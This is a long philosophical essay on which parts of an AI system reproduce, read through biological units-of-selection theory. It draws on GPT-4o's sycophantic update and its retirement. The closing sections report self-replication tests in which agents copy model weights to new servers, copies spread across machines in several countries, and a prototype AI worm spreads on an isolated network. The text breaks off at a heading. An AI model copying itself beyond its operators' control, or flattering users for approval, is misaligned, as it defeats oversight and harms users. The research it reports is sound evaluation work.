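# What reproduces in AI: weights, checkpoints, instances and personas as units of selection

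## Replicators, interactors and reproducers, and the parts of an AI system

Evolution by natural selection takes place in populations whose members differ from one another, reproduce at different rates and pass on some of their differences. Organisms are the textbook example, but genes, cells and some insect colonies also fit this description. For about half a century, biologists and philosophers have disagreed over which of these is the unit of selection, meaning the thing selection acts on.

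Artificial intelligence raises the same question. People copy AI models, alter them, train new ones from old ones and abandon many of them, and useful or popular models tend to leave more successors. This looks like evolution, but whether it is depends on what, if anything, reproduces. Several parts of an AI system are candidates.

Suppose a company runs one language model, a program that produces text, in a million conversations in a single day. What the model learned in training is stored in a file of numbers, its weights, and every conversation uses those same numbers. One could say that reproduction happened a million times, because each conversation is a separate run with its own history. Someone who counts sets of weights would say it happened once, when training produced the current set. One could also argue that nothing reproduced, because the weights did not change during the day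 and no conversation started another. People who give these answers can agree on all the facts of computing, but they are counting different things and have different ideas of what it takes to reproduce.

### Lewontin's three conditions

The most economical statement of what evolution needs comes from a geneticist, Lewontin (1970), in *The Units of Selection*, who boiled Darwin's argument down to three principles:

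1. Individuals in a population differ in form, physiology or behaviour (variation).
2. Individuals that differ in these ways survive and reproduce at different rates (differences in reproduction, or fitness).
3. There is a correlation between parents and offspring in how much each contributes to future generations (heredity).

The population evolves while all three hold. Heredity here means only that differences between parents tend to reappear between their offspring. Lewontin specified no mechanism for it and noted that a population would evolve just as well if offspring resembled their parents because of culture. He also did not require scarcity. Two strains of bacteria in more broth than they can use still undergo selection if one strain divides faster.

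His review includes an experiment without organisms, in which the biochemist Sol Spiegelman and his colleagues mixed the building blocks of RNA with an enzyme that copies RNA, then added a template molecule to start the copying. Occasional copying mistakes produced mutants. When the mixture also contained a chemical that hinders RNA synthesis, one mutant doubled every 2.0 minutes and the original type every 4.1. Without the chemical, both doubled every minute, so the mutant had an advantage only when the chemical was present. The population evolved even though the enzyme did all the copying, so dependence on outside machinery does not by itself rule out a candidate.

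The philosopher Peter Godfrey-Smith turned Lewontin's principles into a general test. In *Individuals*, Godfrey-Smith (2018) counts things as units of selection if they vary, pass on traits in reproduction and differ in reproductive success. He applies the test to artifacts and ideas as readily as to genes and groups. Passing it does not make a candidate important, since some of the evolutionary processes it identifies are trivial. The main difficulty is deciding what counts as reproduction.

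### Replicators, vehicles and interactors

In *The Selfish Gene* (1976), the biologist Richard Dawkins argued that in sexual species only genes last long enough to be units of selection. An organism's combination of genes breaks up when the organism reproduces, but a single gene can persist through its copies for many generations. Dawkins generalised the gene to the replicator, which he later defined as "anything in the universe of which copies are made". A successful replicator needs longevity, fecundity and accurate copying, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Replication and Reproduction* (2001). He called the organism a vehicle, a fairly discrete thing that houses replicators and helps them spread.

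Critics such as the palaeontologist Stephen Jay Gould replied that selection cannot act on single genes, because whole organisms live or die. Godfrey-Smith (2000), in *The Replicator in Retrospect*, treats this as a dispute between people who stressed different parts of the same account of selection, and he credits the philosopher David Hull with resolving it. Hull saw that "unit of selection" had come to cover two roles. He defined a replicator as "an entity that passes on its structure largely intact in successive replications". An interactor meets its environment as a cohesive whole, and what happens to it there causes some replicators to leave more copies than others. Hull used "interactor" in place of Dawkins's "vehicle", which suggests a passive machine carrying genes.

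In the peppered moth, different things do the two jobs. A single gene determines the moth's colour. One variant makes it dark, and another makes it pale with black speckles. Dark moths became common in Britain when soot blackened the trees, and they have declined quickly since 1970. In *Selective bird predation on the peppered moth*, Cook, Grant and colleagues (2012) analysed the last experiment of the biologist Michael Majerus, who released 4,864 moths onto branches at an unpolluted site near Cambridge over six years. Four hours after sunrise he counted the missing moths, and he had seen birds eat about a quarter of them. In total, 100 of the 342 dark moths were missing, compared with 963 of the 4,522 pale ones. After allowing for differences between years, Cook and colleagues estimated that a dark moth's daily survival was about 91 per cent of a pale moth's.

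The birds ate whole moths, so the moths are the interactors. No moth is a copy of an earlier moth, since each has a new mixture of its two parents' genes. The colour variants were copied from one generation to the next, so they are the replicators. The dark variant grew rarer because birds ate the moths that carried it.

One thing can also be both a replicator and an interactor. Hull put bacteria in both categories, since a bacterium divides into two cells much like itself. Dawkins disagreed, arguing that only the bacterium's genome replicates because an organism cannot pass on changes in its own structure. This disagreement is relevant to AI, where it is easy to find things that change in use but do not pass on those changes. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Units and Levels of Selection* (2005) describes questions that other writers have added to Hull's two, including who benefits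 from an adaptation. The question "What is the unit of selection?" therefore can't be answered until the person asking it specifies a role.

### Evolution without exact copying

Godfrey-Smith holds that evolution can occur without replicators, although Dawkins and Hull both tended to write as if every evolutionary process must contain one. Lewontin's third principle requires offspring to resemble their parents more than they resemble a randomly chosen member of the population, but the resemblance can be weak.

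A small numerical example in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy makes this concrete. Take two asexual parents, one of size 0.75 and one of size 1. The smaller has three offspring, of sizes 0.8, 0.8 and 0.95, which average 0.85. The larger has four, of sizes 0.8, 0.8, 1 and 1, which average 0.9. Heritability, written h², is the slope of the line that relates the offspring's average to the parent's size:

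h² = (0.90 − 0.85) / (1.00 − 0.75) = 0.2

Only two of the seven offspring match their parent, but average size still rises, from 0.875 among the parents to about 0.879 among the offspring. The larger parent's extra child accounts for the whole rise, so selection is occurring, though slowly. If both parents had left the same number of offspring, the average would have stayed at 0.875.

In a second version, the smaller parent's offspring measure 0.5, 0.75 and 1, and the larger parent's measure 0.75, 0.75, 1.25 and 1.25. Each family now averages its parent's size, so h² equals 1, although none of the larger parent's offspring matches it in size. The average rises to about 0.893.

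Defenders of the replicator reply that when offspring differ from their parents, a kind of mutation is mixed in with the selection, and that the replicator account describes what selection would do alone. That may be right for the pure case, but in saying so they concede that actual evolution can proceed without copies. Whether two things count as copies also depends on how finely one describes them, which the encyclopedia treats as a more serious problem. Two AI models with the same exam score are copies by that measure but may differ in nearly every weight.

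The replicator concept is still useful, and Godfrey-Smith keeps it with a more careful definition: Y is a replicate of X if the two are similar in relevant respects and X was causally involved in producing Y in a way responsible for the similarity. A page on a photocopier counts as a replicator because, although the machine does the copying, the page is the reason the copy looks as it does. A parent's thumb does not count, even though thumbs recur in every human generation, because it doesn't transmit variation to the child's thumb.

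The definition becomes hard to apply where inheritance is indirect. A young bird that learns its song from adults hears sound waves and forms a structure in its brain, which it later uses to produce sound waves of its own. A change in either the sound or the brain structure can reach the next bird. The longer the path and the more causes involved, the less true it is that any one object is responsible for the resemblance. Godfrey-Smith thinks much of human culture is like this.

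### Reproducers, and the dispute over shared matter

If copying is a special case, reproduction is the more basic notion, and several philosophers have rebuilt the theory around it. James Griesemer calls the basic unit a reproducer. *Darwinian Populations and Natural Selection* (Godfrey-Smith 2009) quotes his definition of reproduction as "multiplication with material overlap of propagules with developmental capacity". A propagule is whatever starts a new individual, such as a seed or a fertilised egg.

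Griesemer's definition of reproduction requires material overlap and development. Material overlap means that part of the parent's body becomes part of the offspring, as when a cell divides. Development means that the offspring has to acquire the ability to reproduce by changing over its lifetime. On Griesemer's view, replication is the form that reproduction takes once living things have evolved a coding system such as DNA.

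Godfrey-Smith also puts reproduction first, but he rejects both requirements as too narrow. His main counterexample is retroviruses, such as HIV. A retrovirus carries its genes as RNA. It causes the cell it infects to acquire a DNA version of them, and the cell later transcribes that DNA back into RNA and makes the protein coats for new virus particles. Unless material happens to be recycled, no part of a new particle was ever part of the old one. Retroviruses still evolve, as doctors who treat HIV patients know.

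Prions are a more extreme case. A prion is a misfolded protein that can make other proteins of the same kind misfold, causing diseases such as mad cow disease. The "offspring" protein already existed and receives only a shape from the "parent". Godfrey-Smith calls this formal reproduction, because the parent supplies form without matter, but he admits the prion is a very dubious example of it. It may be better to say that the first protein transformed the second.

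Griesemer replied in *Scaffolded Development* (2013) that HIV is a reproducer whose development depends on the cell around it, and that the material relations between parent and offspring virus are more complex than a contrast of form and matter allows. He later said that Godfrey-Smith had read too much into "material overlap", and that his own main concern was that parents cause their progeny. On the strict reading, which requires material overlap, the retrovirus looks like a decisive counterexample to his view. On the looser reading, the two philosophers are close, since both require a causal line from parent to offspring. The choice of reading matters for AI because no matter passes from the old copy to the new when someone downloads a file, so the strict reading would rule out nearly every AI case in advance.

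Godfrey-Smith has explicitly accepted that descent can pass through a computer. In a set of reviews and replies on his book, Dennett, Sterelny and colleagues (2011), *Darwinian Populations and Natural Selection*, the philosopher Daniel Dennett imagined a couple whose genomes a laboratory reads into a computer. A program shuffles the two sequences as the body does when it makes eggs and sperm, and joins the results into a new genome. A laboratory then builds that DNA and places it in a human egg, which grows into a child, Hal. Dennett concluded that inheritance is the transmission of information. Godfrey-Smith resisted this, arguing that the re-creation of structure in a new generation is what matters, but he agreed that Hal is the couple's offspring. When the biologist Craig Venter announced a bacterium with a laboratory-made genome a few days later, Godfrey-Smith remarked that it had a formal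 parent and a material parent.

### Simple, collective and scaffolded reproducers

Godfrey-Smith counts viruses as reproducers. To mark how much they differ from cells, he sorts reproducers by where the machinery that reproduces them is located.

A simple reproducer has the machinery inside it and takes only energy and raw materials from outside. A bacterial cell is the standard example. A collective reproducer has parts that can themselves reproduce, largely through their own resources. One example is the green alga *Volvox carteri*, which lives in colonies where some cells swim and others specialise in producing new colonies. A scaffolded reproducer depends on elaborate machinery outside itself, as a virus depends on the cell that copies its genes and builds its coat. The borders between the types are not sharp. Animal and plant cells, for example, are mostly simple reproducers, but they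 contain mitochondria, which descend from once independent bacteria and still multiply partly on their own schedule.

With collectives, it can also be hard to tell whether the group reproduces or only its members do. A buffalo herd that grows and splits has not obviously reproduced. Godfrey-Smith looks for three marks, each a matter of degree: a bottleneck, where the life cycle narrows to one or a few cells before growing again; a division of labour between parts that found new collectives and parts that do not; and overall integration. The bottleneck matters because a small change in a single founding cell can affect everything that grows from it. *Volvox* does fairly well on these measures, while the herd does badly. The same marks are relevant to teams of AI agents.

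Scaffolding is the category that will apply to AI most often, because a file cannot copy itself. Outside help can go beyond copying machinery. In *ecological scaffolding*, the environment imposes Darwinian properties on groups that lack them, for instance because food comes in separate patches. *Major evolutionary transitions in individuality between humans and AI* applies the idea to partnerships of people and AI, which might eventually replicate as a unit. This kind of scaffolding can be deliberate, as when a breeder or a company decides what reproduces.

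### The parts of an AI system, in the order in which they arise

A language model begins as a training recipe, which consists of the code, settings and selection of data that developers use to train it. The settings include the size of the network and how large a correction the program makes at each training step. The recipe is mostly text, so people can copy it exactly, publish it, or change one line and try again.

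Training turns the recipe into weights. The program usually starts from random numbers, billions of them in a large model, and has the network predict pieces of text. It then adjusts the numbers slightly to reduce the errors, and repeats this many times. Later stages train the model to follow instructions and solve problems. Two runs of the same recipe from different random starting points produce weights that differ almost everywhere, though the two models may behave much alike. The recipe thus helps determine the weights without resembling them, roughly as genes help determine a body.

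Training overwrites a model's weights, so developers save copies at intervals, called checkpoints. An unbroken training run resembles metamorphosis more than reproduction. In metamorphosis, as Godfrey-Smith points out, one "parent" can have only one "offspring", so nothing multiplies. But if developers start two further runs from the same checkpoint with different data, a single ancestor has two descendants.

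Eventually the developers choose a checkpoint to put into service, and this becomes the released weights. Some companies keep the file on computers they control and sell access to the model. Others publish it, so that anyone with enough storage can download an exact copy. A downloader can also round the numbers to save memory, which gives an inexact copy, or fine-tune the model, which means training it further from the existing weights. A copy of the released weights very clearly meets Godfrey-Smith's definition of a replicate, because the new file has the numbers it has as a result of the old one. The network and disk carry out the copying.

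To use the model, an operator loads the weights into the memory of specialised chips. Each loaded set of weights is a server copy, and a large model may need several chips to hold one. A server copy handles many conversations at the same time, so there are far fewer server copies than conversations. Successive replies in one conversation can also come from different server copies, because another copy can continue the conversation from the text so far.

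An instance is one running use of the model, such as a single conversation or a session in which the model works through a programming task. Instances differ mainly in their text, which consists of the instructions, the user's messages and the replies already produced. The software also normally picks each next word partly at random, so two instances that start from the same message soon diverge. Ordinary use doesn't alter the weights, and whatever an instance picks up is lost when it ends unless a person or program stores a record.

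That storage is one job of the harness, the software around a model that gives it tools, memory and instructions. A harness may let the model search the web, run programs or send messages, and it may keep files of notes that later instances read. People usually use "agent" to mean a model with a harness that lets it act over many steps. The harness and the memory are separate from the weights, so an operator can put a new model into an old harness, or copy the memory and start two agents from it. Changes made during use can survive in the harness or the memory even though the weights stay fixed.

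The last part is the persona, a recognisable character that a model takes on through training or a prompt. Most commercial assistants have a default persona, which training has built into the weights. A paragraph of instructions can produce a different persona for the length of a conversation, and may produce a recognisably similar one in another company's model. There is therefore no one-to-one match between personas and sets of weights. Like the birdsong, a persona that spreads through text alternates between two forms, in this case written words and activity inside a network.

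### Five questions for every case

These parts multiply in different ways and at very different rates, and a finding about one is little evidence about the others. Five questions distinguish them.

1. What does the process copy or rebuild? Copying a weight file carries its structure over directly. Retraining from a recipe builds new weights, and there the recipe is what has been copied. An answer should name one part of the system, because "the model" can mean the file, the running instance or the character that users talk to.

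2. What machinery does the work? All the candidates need hardware, as all viruses need cells. They differ in how much else they need, from a single command that the model itself can issue to a company's engineers and a data centre.

3. Which differences carry over? This is Lewontin's heredity. The cleanest evidence is an alteration in one parent that turns up in its offspring and not in the offspring of others. Mere recurrence proves nothing, or thumbs would be replicators.

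4. What meets the environment? For AI the environment includes users, buyers, benchmark tests and the engineers who decide what to keep. The interactor is whatever they encounter as a whole, often an instance in its harness, and its successes must affect how many descendants something has. If they do not, Lewontin's second condition fails.

5. Can the offspring reproduce in turn? Worker bees in a honey bee colony do not, although the colony does. Biologists who disagree about much else look for lines of descent that continue: the philosopher Kim Sterelny and his co-authors, who wanted to count burrows and birdsongs as replicators alongside genes, still required that the copies be copies of copies.

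## One set of weights, many conversations: the case of GPT-4o

OpenAI introduced the language model GPT-4o into its chatbot, ChatGPT, in May 2024. By the summer of 2025 it was the default model for most users. The name refers to more than one set of weights, because OpenAI released five major updates to the ChatGPT version in the first year, each with new training. The weights stayed fixed between updates, however many people were using them, so the model makes a fairly simple first case.

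### A rollback, a return and a retirement

The best documented update, from April 2025, lasted only a few days. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains how the company makes its updates. Developers take a base model, which has learned to predict text but not yet to behave as an assistant, and train it on examples of good responses. They then apply reinforcement learning, in which the model writes responses, a set of reward signals scores them, and training makes the higher-scoring kinds more likely. Staff test many small changes to this process separately and combine them in a single candidate. One of the changes in the April update was a new reward signal built from users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings.

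In OpenAI's account, staff chose among changes to the training, merged them, and then had to decide whether to launch the result or keep the existing version. The account does not describe a contest among rival checkpoints. Test scores looked good, and the few users who tried the candidate seemed to like it. Some expert testers said its behaviour "felt" slightly off. OpenAI launched it anyway and completed the rollout on Friday 25 April.

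The new version was sycophantic. It flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. Late on Sunday OpenAI changed the system prompt, the instructions that come before every conversation. On Monday it began to restore the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

The Sunday change replaced only some text, while the Monday change replaced the weights. OpenAI could restore the older version in a day because it did not have to train it again; it must have kept a copy. How the two versions were related is less clear. If each update starts again from the base model, as OpenAI's description suggests, the April version was a sister of the one it replaced rather than a descendant.

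OpenAI launched GPT-5 on 7 August 2025 and removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT at the same time. Many users were angry. Simon Willison's *The surprise deprecation of GPT-4o for ChatGPT consumers* (2025) quotes one who relied on GPT-4o for role-play, creative work and "emotional nuance". The next day OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised to bring it back for subscribers to one of the paid plans, and by 12 August every paying user could select it. GPT-4o's weights stayed in use throughout, because OpenAI kept selling access to the model through its API, the interface through which other companies' software uses its models. Meanwhile, when ChatGPT users reopened old GPT-4o conversations, GPT-5 continued them from the existing text, using a different set of weights.

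OpenAI removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT for the second time on 13 February 2026. OpenAI (2026) reported that only 0.1 per cent of users still chose it each day. That figure probably understates its popularity among people who could choose it, since the August restoration covered only paying users. The company also wrote that feedback from GPT-4o's admirers had "directly shaped" the personality of the newer GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2. According to OpenAI's *Retiring GPT-4o and other ChatGPT models*, existing conversations again moved to newer models, while ChatGPT's voice and image features continued to run on separate models with a base similar to GPT-4o's.

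Two versions of GPT-4o, dated August and November 2024, still run in the API as of early December 2026. OpenAI plans to shut them down on 14 January 2027. It may keep their weights after that, because it says some developers may be able to arrange dedicated capacity for a model after its shutdown date, which would require a copy.

### Weights as replicators, conversations as interactors

In this history, the weights are the obvious candidate for Hull's replicator, and the conversations are the obvious candidates for his interactors. The weights keep their structure when operators copy them onto servers. Users meet the model one conversation at a time, and how those conversations go affects which weights the company keeps running.

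The first half of this seems right, but the second half needs more care. A bird that eats a dark moth immediately destroys that moth's genes, whereas when a conversation goes badly, the user closes the window and the same weights go on serving other people. Nor does a good conversation cause a server to copy its weights. It only adds to total demand, and an operator may load more copies when that demand is heavy.

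Conversations affected the fate of GPT-4o's weights once people or software had aggregated them. Users' ratings went into the reward signal, which influenced the next set of weights and so helped determine which variants came into existence. The results of user trials informed the decision to launch, and complaints and usage figures informed the decisions to restore GPT-4o and later to retire it. Only these three decisions selected among weights that already existed.

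In April, thumbs-up counts were both a reward in training and one of the measures in the user trial, so the trial partly measured what the training had just increased. This may be one reason the good result gave so little warning.

Selection can still occur when humans make the decisions, just as pigeons evolve when a breeder chooses which birds reproduce. But the human decisions made OpenAI's measurements and its staff's judgment part of these weights' environment, so a version could do well with users while doing badly with the people who controlled the servers.

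A single conversation may also not be the right interactor. In *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, its first statement on the rollback, OpenAI admitted that it had relied too much on short-term feedback and had not fully considered how people's interactions with ChatGPT change over time. A flattering reply can please the reader and earn a good rating while months of such replies do harm. The April version may therefore have succeeded in individual conversations but failed overall.

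Biologists face a similar problem when they ask whether selection acts on groups. One answer, described in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, is that a group is an interactor if its traits affect reproductive success in a way that does not reduce to what happens among its members. By this test, a deployed version, made up of all the conversations running on it, may be an interactor too, because OpenAI withdrew the April version over a pattern that individual ratings had missed. The claim is tentative, since OpenAI's account gives no figures that would separate the effect of the pattern from that of many individual bad replies.

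Conversations are poor candidates for the replicator. Even a brilliant exchange with GPT-4o passes nothing on to later models or conversations unless someone trains a model on its text or a harness saves it as memory.

GPT-4o's weights, by contrast, were what Dawkins called an active replicator, one that affects its own chance of being copied, as a gene does when it helps build a body. The style the weights produced led people to demand the model's return. VentureBeat reported one critic's view that this was the problem, because GPT-4o catered to people's preferences so well that it changed their behaviour in ways that resisted its retirement. The model didn't have to want this, just as plants don't have to want anything for their sweet berries to get birds to spread their seeds. A passive replicator has no effect on its chance of being copied. *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines* (Freitas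 and Merkle, 2004) gives the example of a stretch of DNA that the cell never transcribes. A checkpoint that sits in storage and never runs is also passive.

### Growth or reproduction

Even if a conversation has no descendants, starting one might still be a kind of reproduction, since each new conversation is the same kind of thing as the last and there are a great many of them.

Botanists have a similar difficulty with the quaking aspen. Hundreds or thousands of trunks that look like separate trees may have grown from one root system and still be connected to it. Each trunk is called a ramet, and the whole genetic individual is called a genet. The best known grove, Pando in Utah, has around 47,000 trunks. Whether it is a large population or one plant that has grown depends on whether botanists count ramets or genets.

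In *The Pando Problem*, the AI safety researcher Jan Kulveit compares AI systems to this grove. The "individual" in an AI system could be a single conversation, everything that runs on the same weights, or a family of models that keeps its name and roughly its character through successive updates. Kulveit doesn't choose among these. His main concern is that people talk about AI systems scheming or preserving their goals without asking which of them is supposed to be doing it.

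The aspen nevertheless suggests an argument, which Kulveit does not make, that starting a conversation is closer to growth than to reproduction. A new conversation draws on existing weights, much as a new trunk draws on existing roots. For Godfrey-Smith, reproduction means that one or more parents make a new individual of broadly their own kind. A new conversation normally has no such parent, because earlier conversations did not make it and the weights that helped to make it are not a conversation. The weights have not reproduced either, since there is still only one set.

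The main counterargument is that conversations pass through a bottleneck. Each begins from almost nothing, often just a system prompt and a first message, and Godfrey-Smith uses bottlenecks to tell reproduction from growth. But a bottleneck only helps to show where one individual stops and the next begins, and a conversation still has no parent.

If anything, an aspen trunk is too independent to be a good comparison for a conversation. A strawberry plant that grows from a runner has its own roots and can survive after the runner breaks. A conversation without any weights to run it is only text, which makes it more like a leaf. Another model can continue from that text, though. Kulveit also discusses grafting, in which a branch from one apple tree grows on the trunk of another, and this is a fair comparison for a GPT-4o conversation reopened in GPT-5.

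The growth argument doesn't apply to every case in which the weights are identical. Dandelions can produce seeds that are clones of the parent, and the biologist Daniel Janzen argued in 1977 that all the plants in such a clone are scattered parts of one individual, comparable to a very large tree without a trunk. By the same reasoning, every copy of a weight file in the world would be part of a single growing thing.

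Godfrey-Smith has two objections to Janzen. The first is that cells mutate as they divide, so even a single body is only approximately uniform. This has little force for weights, because computers can copy a file exactly. The second objection does apply to weights. Janzen's view implies that bacteria that divide without mutating do not reproduce. If one strain in a dish tolerates a toxin and overruns another that does not, this would not count as natural selection, which is hard to accept. Likewise, if people download one published model ten thousand times and its rival ten times, calling both cases growth hides the difference that matters. So copying weights can be reproduction even though starting a conversation is not.

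### Master files and server copies

When an operator loads GPT-4o onto another set of chips, this creates a second copy of the weights, which is enough to make them a replicator under Dawkins's definition. The new copy may still not produce a long line of further copies. Dawkins accounted for this by distinguishing germ-line replicators from dead-end ones, a distinction Freitas and Merkle also summarise. A germ-line replicator, such as a gene in an egg or sperm cell, is a potential ancestor of an indefinitely long line of replicators. A dead-end replicator, such as most genes in the rest of the body, can be copied only a limited number of times.

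A company's master file, the stored copy from which it loads its servers and can start further training, fits the first description. The server copies, which do all the work of answering users, fit the second. The operator can erase them when demand falls or a new version arrives. Losing a server copy matters little while the master file exists, but if every stored copy were lost, the line would end when the last server stopped.

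A replicator belongs to the germ line if it could have descendants. The philosopher Robert Brandon pointed out that a gene in a sperm cell that never fertilises an egg is still a germ-line replicator. A master file of GPT-4o would likewise remain in the germ line as long as someone might train a new model from it, even if nobody ever did.

However, a server copy physically has the same potential, because it has all the same numbers and an engineer with access could write them back to disk and start training. This weakens the analogy with animals less than it seems to, because most cells in an animal's body also carry more or less the whole genome. They are dead ends because nothing in the animal's normal life turns them into eggs or sperm. Security controls and the company's habits keep a server copy from becoming an ancestor. If a thief copied weights from a server and trained a new model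 from them, a supposed dead end would become an ancestor with its numbers unchanged. AI is closer to plants in this respect, since a small part of a plant can often regenerate the whole.

Some of GPT-4o's actual descendants are also less independent than offspring usually are. Customers could fine-tune the model through OpenAI's service to make versions for their own purposes. OpenAI controls these versions as well as the base model, and shuts them down on the same schedule. Grown offspring normally survive a parent's death, so the fine-tuned versions are more like trunks on a shared root.

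### Two checkpoints and two winners

An invented example shows how much depends on what one counts. A company has two checkpoints, A and B. It runs A on 1,000 server copies for its chatbot and trains no new models from it. It runs B on 10 server copies for research but trains four new models from it. Each server copy handles 2,000 conversations a day. After a year, the company retires both checkpoints and runs each of B's four successors on 500 server copies.

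| What is counted | Checkpoint A | Checkpoint B |
|---|---:|---:|
| Server copies in year one | 1,000 | 10 |
| Conversations per day in year one | 2,000,000 | 20,000 |
| Successor models | 0 | 4 |
| Server copies of successors in year two | 0 | 2,000 |

In the first year, 1,000 of the 1,010 server copies, or 99 per cent, are copies of A. In the second year, every running copy descends from B. If A had a warm manner and B a terse one, nearly everyone who used the company's models in the first year would have used the warm one, but the second year's models would have inherited any terseness that remained from B.

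Both counts are valid, but they measure different things. A whale has far more cells than a mouse, but no biologist would call it fitter for that reason. If we treat the server copies as cells of one large body, B won, but if we treat them as separate bacteria, A was winning until the company removed them. The germ-line distinction supports the first view here, because none of A's thousand copies left descendants.

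The two counts need not diverge like this. If a company usually trained its next model from whichever checkpoint users liked best, wide use would predict many successors, and success in conversation would contribute to fitness in the ordinary sense. It is hard to tell whether this was true of GPT-4o, because OpenAI says that users' feedback about it shaped GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 but doesn't say whether it trained either model from GPT-4o's weights. If the newer models are warmer because people asked for warmth, the resemblance came about through complaints and design decisions. GPT-4o would then be one of several causes, and the case for calling the newer models its offspring would be weak.

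### What survival can explain

Users who protested in August 2025 won GPT-4o another six months in ChatGPT. This was survival, which is easy to confuse with reproduction because keeping a checkpoint in service involves multiplying its copies on servers. In Dawkins's notion of longevity, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains, no physical gene lasts very long, but the form its copies share endures. A checkpoint endures in the same way, since its pattern of numbers persists even as chips fail and operators erase and reload the weights.

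An organism or a checkpoint can last a long time without leaving many descendants, or leave many despite lasting only briefly. Pacific salmon die soon after they spawn, and a checkpoint could likewise leave many successors after a few weeks in service. Newer models did not always stay in service long either. OpenAI retired GPT-5.1 from ChatGPT on 11 March 2026, less than a month after it retired the older GPT-4o.

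Survival can explain why a particular model is in use at a particular time. It can also explain why the available models tend to be likeable, if companies keep the checkpoints that people like. But this sorting can't continue for long. Godfrey-Smith notes that a population in which nothing multiplies can have differences in fitness only if it keeps shrinking. A company that starts with ten checkpoints and drops the least popular each month will have one left after nine months, and that one will be no more likeable than it was at the start.

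To improve on the best of the original ten, someone has to make new variants from the survivors, and those variants have to inherit what made the survivors successful. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy similarly separates two senses of adaptation. Dark peppered moths became common through selection, but the ancestral population already included their colour. The beaks of Darwin's finches changed over many rounds of selection into shapes that the ancestral population lacked. OpenAI's choices between versions of GPT-4o could make one existing variant more common than another, as happened with the moths. For a change like the finches', later models would have to build on what those choices had preserved, and OpenAI's account of GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 does not establish that they did.

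## Models that copy their own weights: the replication tests of 2024 to 2026

OpenAI's engineers decided when to copy GPT-4o's weights and where to put the copies. Since late 2024, several research groups have tested whether AI agents can copy themselves to another computer when told to. The agent has to find its weight file, transfer it, install the software that runs it and check that the new copy responds. These tests don't measure whether a model would do this without being told to.

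### The first complete copies

In December 2024, researchers at Fudan University in Shanghai reported that two open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download, had copied themselves. *Have frontier AI systems surpassed the self-replicating red line*, a commentary on their work, gives the success rates as 50 per cent for Llama 3.1-70B and 90 per cent for Qwen2.5-72B. The group then ran ten trials on each of 32 models and reported in *Large language model-powered AI systems achieve self-replication with no human intervention* (Pan, Dai and colleagues, 2025) that 11 made at least one working copy. The best two succeeded in seven trials out of ten. A model with 14 billion parameters, small enough to run on a personal computer, succeeded in three.

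Each agent had to copy its weights and harness into a new container, a sealed-off software environment that behaves like a separate computer. The old and new containers ran on the same physical server. A trial succeeded if the model and harness were both running in the new container and answered a greeting, whether or not the copy made another copy.

Pan and colleagues required a copy to keep working if the original stopped, so they concentrated on open-weight models. An agent whose model runs on a company's servers could copy its harness, but the new harness would still send every request to those servers. If the company shut them down, the agent and its copy would both stop. In earlier tests by OpenAI, Google DeepMind and the evaluation group METR, the model's task was to install a small open-weight model, such as Mistral-7B or GPT-J, instead of itself.

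In April 2025 the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) published *RepliBench*, which tests the component skills of replication separately. Black, Stickland and colleagues devised 20 families of tasks, including obtaining computing power and keeping a copy running. In 15 of the 20, the best model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, had a better than even chance of succeeding at least once in ten attempts. They concluded that current models posed no credible threat of self-replication. One task tests whether a copy can make further copies, which matters most for evolution. AISI cautions that a model could pass every component task and still fail to complete the whole process.

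### Copies that make further copies

Palisade Research, a group that studies dangerous AI capabilities, tested the whole process in *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* (Air, Volkov and colleagues, 2026). The researchers had agents copy the weights, the harness and the inference software, which loads the weights and generates text with them, to a new server. The server already had suitable chips. The researchers told the agent which machine to target and left out the defences that a real target would have.

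| Agent | Weights it copied | Runs without refusal | Weights arrived | New copy responded |
|---|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Qwen3.5-35B | its own | 25 | 0 | 0 |
| Qwen3.6-35B | its own | 31 | 4 | 4 (13%) |
| Qwen3.5-122B | its own | 47 | 9 | 9 (19%) |
| Qwen3.6-27B | its own | 48 | 27 | 16 (33%) |
| Claude Opus 4 | Qwen3.5-122B's | 36 | 8 | 2 (6%) |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | Qwen3.5-122B's | 37 | 32 | 6 (16%) |
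| Claude Opus 4.6 | Qwen3.5-122B's | 36 | 35 | 29 (81%) |

These percentages leave out the runs in which a model refused the task. Qwen3.5-122B refused in 77 of 124 runs, so its nine successes are 19 per cent of the other 47 runs and 7 per cent of the total.

The two right-hand columns also give different counts of offspring. Claude Opus 4.5 transferred the weights 32 times but produced only six working models. Counting weight files would give 32 copies. Griesemer holds that offspring have to develop the capacity to reproduce, so the 26 transfers that produced no working model would not count as offspring under his definition.

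To test whether copies could copy themselves in turn, the researchers usually saved a machine on which an agent had installed a working copy, loaded it as a new starting point and ran the test again on a different target. Copies of Qwen3.5-122B made working copies in 10 of 114 runs, and the next generation did so in 6 of 94, again without refusals. The success rate fell from 19 per cent for the original model to 9 and then 6 per cent, but the targets also differed at each step, so the copies were not necessarily getting worse. At these rates, if each copy had only one try, a line of three successive copies would occur about once in a thousand attempts.

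The smaller Qwen3.6-27B did complete such a line in a separate demonstration. Starting from one prompt, it spread from a machine in Canada to others in the United States, Finland and India in 2 hours and 41 minutes, without human help. The researchers then stopped the experiment.

A population of copies grows only if each one leaves more than one working successor on average. At a success rate of 33 per cent, a copy would need more than three tries, and at 6 per cent about 17. Each replication took 30 to 60 minutes, so time would not be the main constraint. Air and colleagues think the likely bottleneck is finding servers that have the right chips and that an agent can get into.

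Guan, Blanchard and colleagues (2026) report a longer test in *AI Agents Enable Adaptive Computer Worms*, using their prototype worm, a program that spreads from one computer to the next without human help. They released it 15 times on an isolated network of 33 machines. Over seven days it copied itself to 20.4 machines on average, and the longest chain of copies reached seven generations. Clark reports in the newsletter *Import AI 467* that the copying step succeeded about 88 per cent of the time, with help from ready-made tools in the harness.

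Only some of these copies included a language model. The worm installed the weights on machines that had a GPU, the type of chip that usually runs large models. On other machines it installed only the harness, which sent its queries to a machine with the weights. The figure of 20.4 therefore counts copies of the harness, and the weights reproduced less often. By the standard of Pan and colleagues, a copy without weights is incomplete because it can't work alone.

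### When Claude installs Qwen

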